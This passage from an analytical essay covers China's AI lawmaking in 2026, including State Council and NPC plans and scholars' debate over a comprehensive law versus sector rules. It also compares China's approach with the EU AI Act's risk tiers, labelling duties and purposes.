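
The government became more insistent in 2026. On 11 May the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious and called for the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation, with review to follow if circumstances allowed, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the AI law, TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*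 (2026) reports. On 4 November Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported another promise to move faster. Two days later the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session in which it passed several laws, including ones on corruption and Antarctica, but none on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

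Meanwhile, the targeted approach has moved into national legislation. In August, lawmakers received a revision of the road traffic law that would set safety rules for self-driving cars, according to People's Daily's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* (2026). Local governments are legislating too, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026), from the state-run news magazine Liaowang, presents their work as exploratory work for later AI safety rules.

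### Small steps or a general law

Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, says in the Legal Daily interview that China should regulate field by field and write a unified law when the time is right. Zhi argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering them all may contain only empty principles, whereas court cases and local experiments can show legislators what works. Zhi would wait until legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how the existing rules perform. These are sensible things to want to know, but none comes with a threshold for how much understanding is enough, so it will always be possible to say that it is too early for a unified law.

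Yao goes further and calls a comprehensive law "by no means the best path". Yao's most interesting evidence is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many countries copied it, but by the time their versions took effect, the EU had begun to doubt parts of the original. A country that copied the AI Act in 2024 would have been in much the same position by July 2026. Yao predicted in May that the EU would find its AI rules extremely difficult to adjust, which now looks wrong because the amendment became law two months later.

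Zhou answers that the existing measures rank too low in the legal hierarchy, which limits their scope and the tools they can provide. This is the best argument for a statute. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, for instance, a ministry can't create a permit requirement through its own rules, so the CAC couldn't introduce the negative list by itself. Even Zhi wants to move the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking law eventually, so the dispute is partly about timing.

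The debate is also about how much a general law should contain. Dai Xin of Peking University, whom Legal Daily interviewed alongside Zhi, wants a framework that names the values everyone must consider and sets out who decides what and by which procedure. Cheng would likewise keep the general law broad and leave self-driving cars and medical AI to their own rules. Xu and Zhang favour a similar combination, as do Su and Shen (2024) in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生"布鲁塞尔效应"吗?*. A short general law with detailed sector rules under it looks like the most promising option, because officials could keep revising the details while people got some basic rights that apply everywhere.

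### How far the two systems could converge

Yao opposes copying the AI Act but thinks its risk tiers are worth trying. Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University is more critical, and warns in *中國人工智能立法* against building a law around a list of risks. Sun argues that the AI Act classifies AI systems by their task and its effect on rights, but neglects how capable they are and how well they can judge. The result may be too much regulation of immature systems and too little of highly autonomous ones.

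This overlooks the Act's extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Sun's own proposal also divides uses into four groups. It puts human judgment first in courts and schools, sets strict safety standards in medicine and driving, puts fairness first in finance, and allows more room for efficiency in media and industry. Sun would add a test of ability, but most of the rest would be familiar to a European regulator.

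There is reasonable evidence that legal techniques are converging. Both systems already require labels on synthetic media, and both Chinese drafts would add general duties and a stricter category for the riskiest AI. The EU has moved toward more specific rules, with sector rules for machinery and bans aimed at particular products. Yao expects AI governance to converge in the long term but stay fragmented in the short term, because countries put their own interests first and competition between China and the United States is growing. Su and Shen also doubt that the AI Act will spread as earlier EU rules did, because countries with strong AI industries may compete to set their own rules.

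A shared technique can still serve different aims. Article 1 of the AI Act refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. Article 1 of the Model AI Law's first version puts regulating AI and safeguarding "national sovereignty, development, and security" first and the rights of individuals and organisations last. Its Article 14 requires AI activities to uphold socialist core values and bars content that harms the national image. According to the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence*, the Interim Measures contain nearly the same requirements, so the drafters were restating existing policy here.

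If someone uses a chatbot to make a satirical video of their own country's leader, both China and the EU require a label. The AI Act relaxes the disclosure rule for obvious satire, so that the label doesn't spoil the work, and has no rule against mocking a leader. In China, the chatbot company would have to decide whether the video damages the national image and, if so, stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Adopting the EU's risk tiers would not remove these duties.
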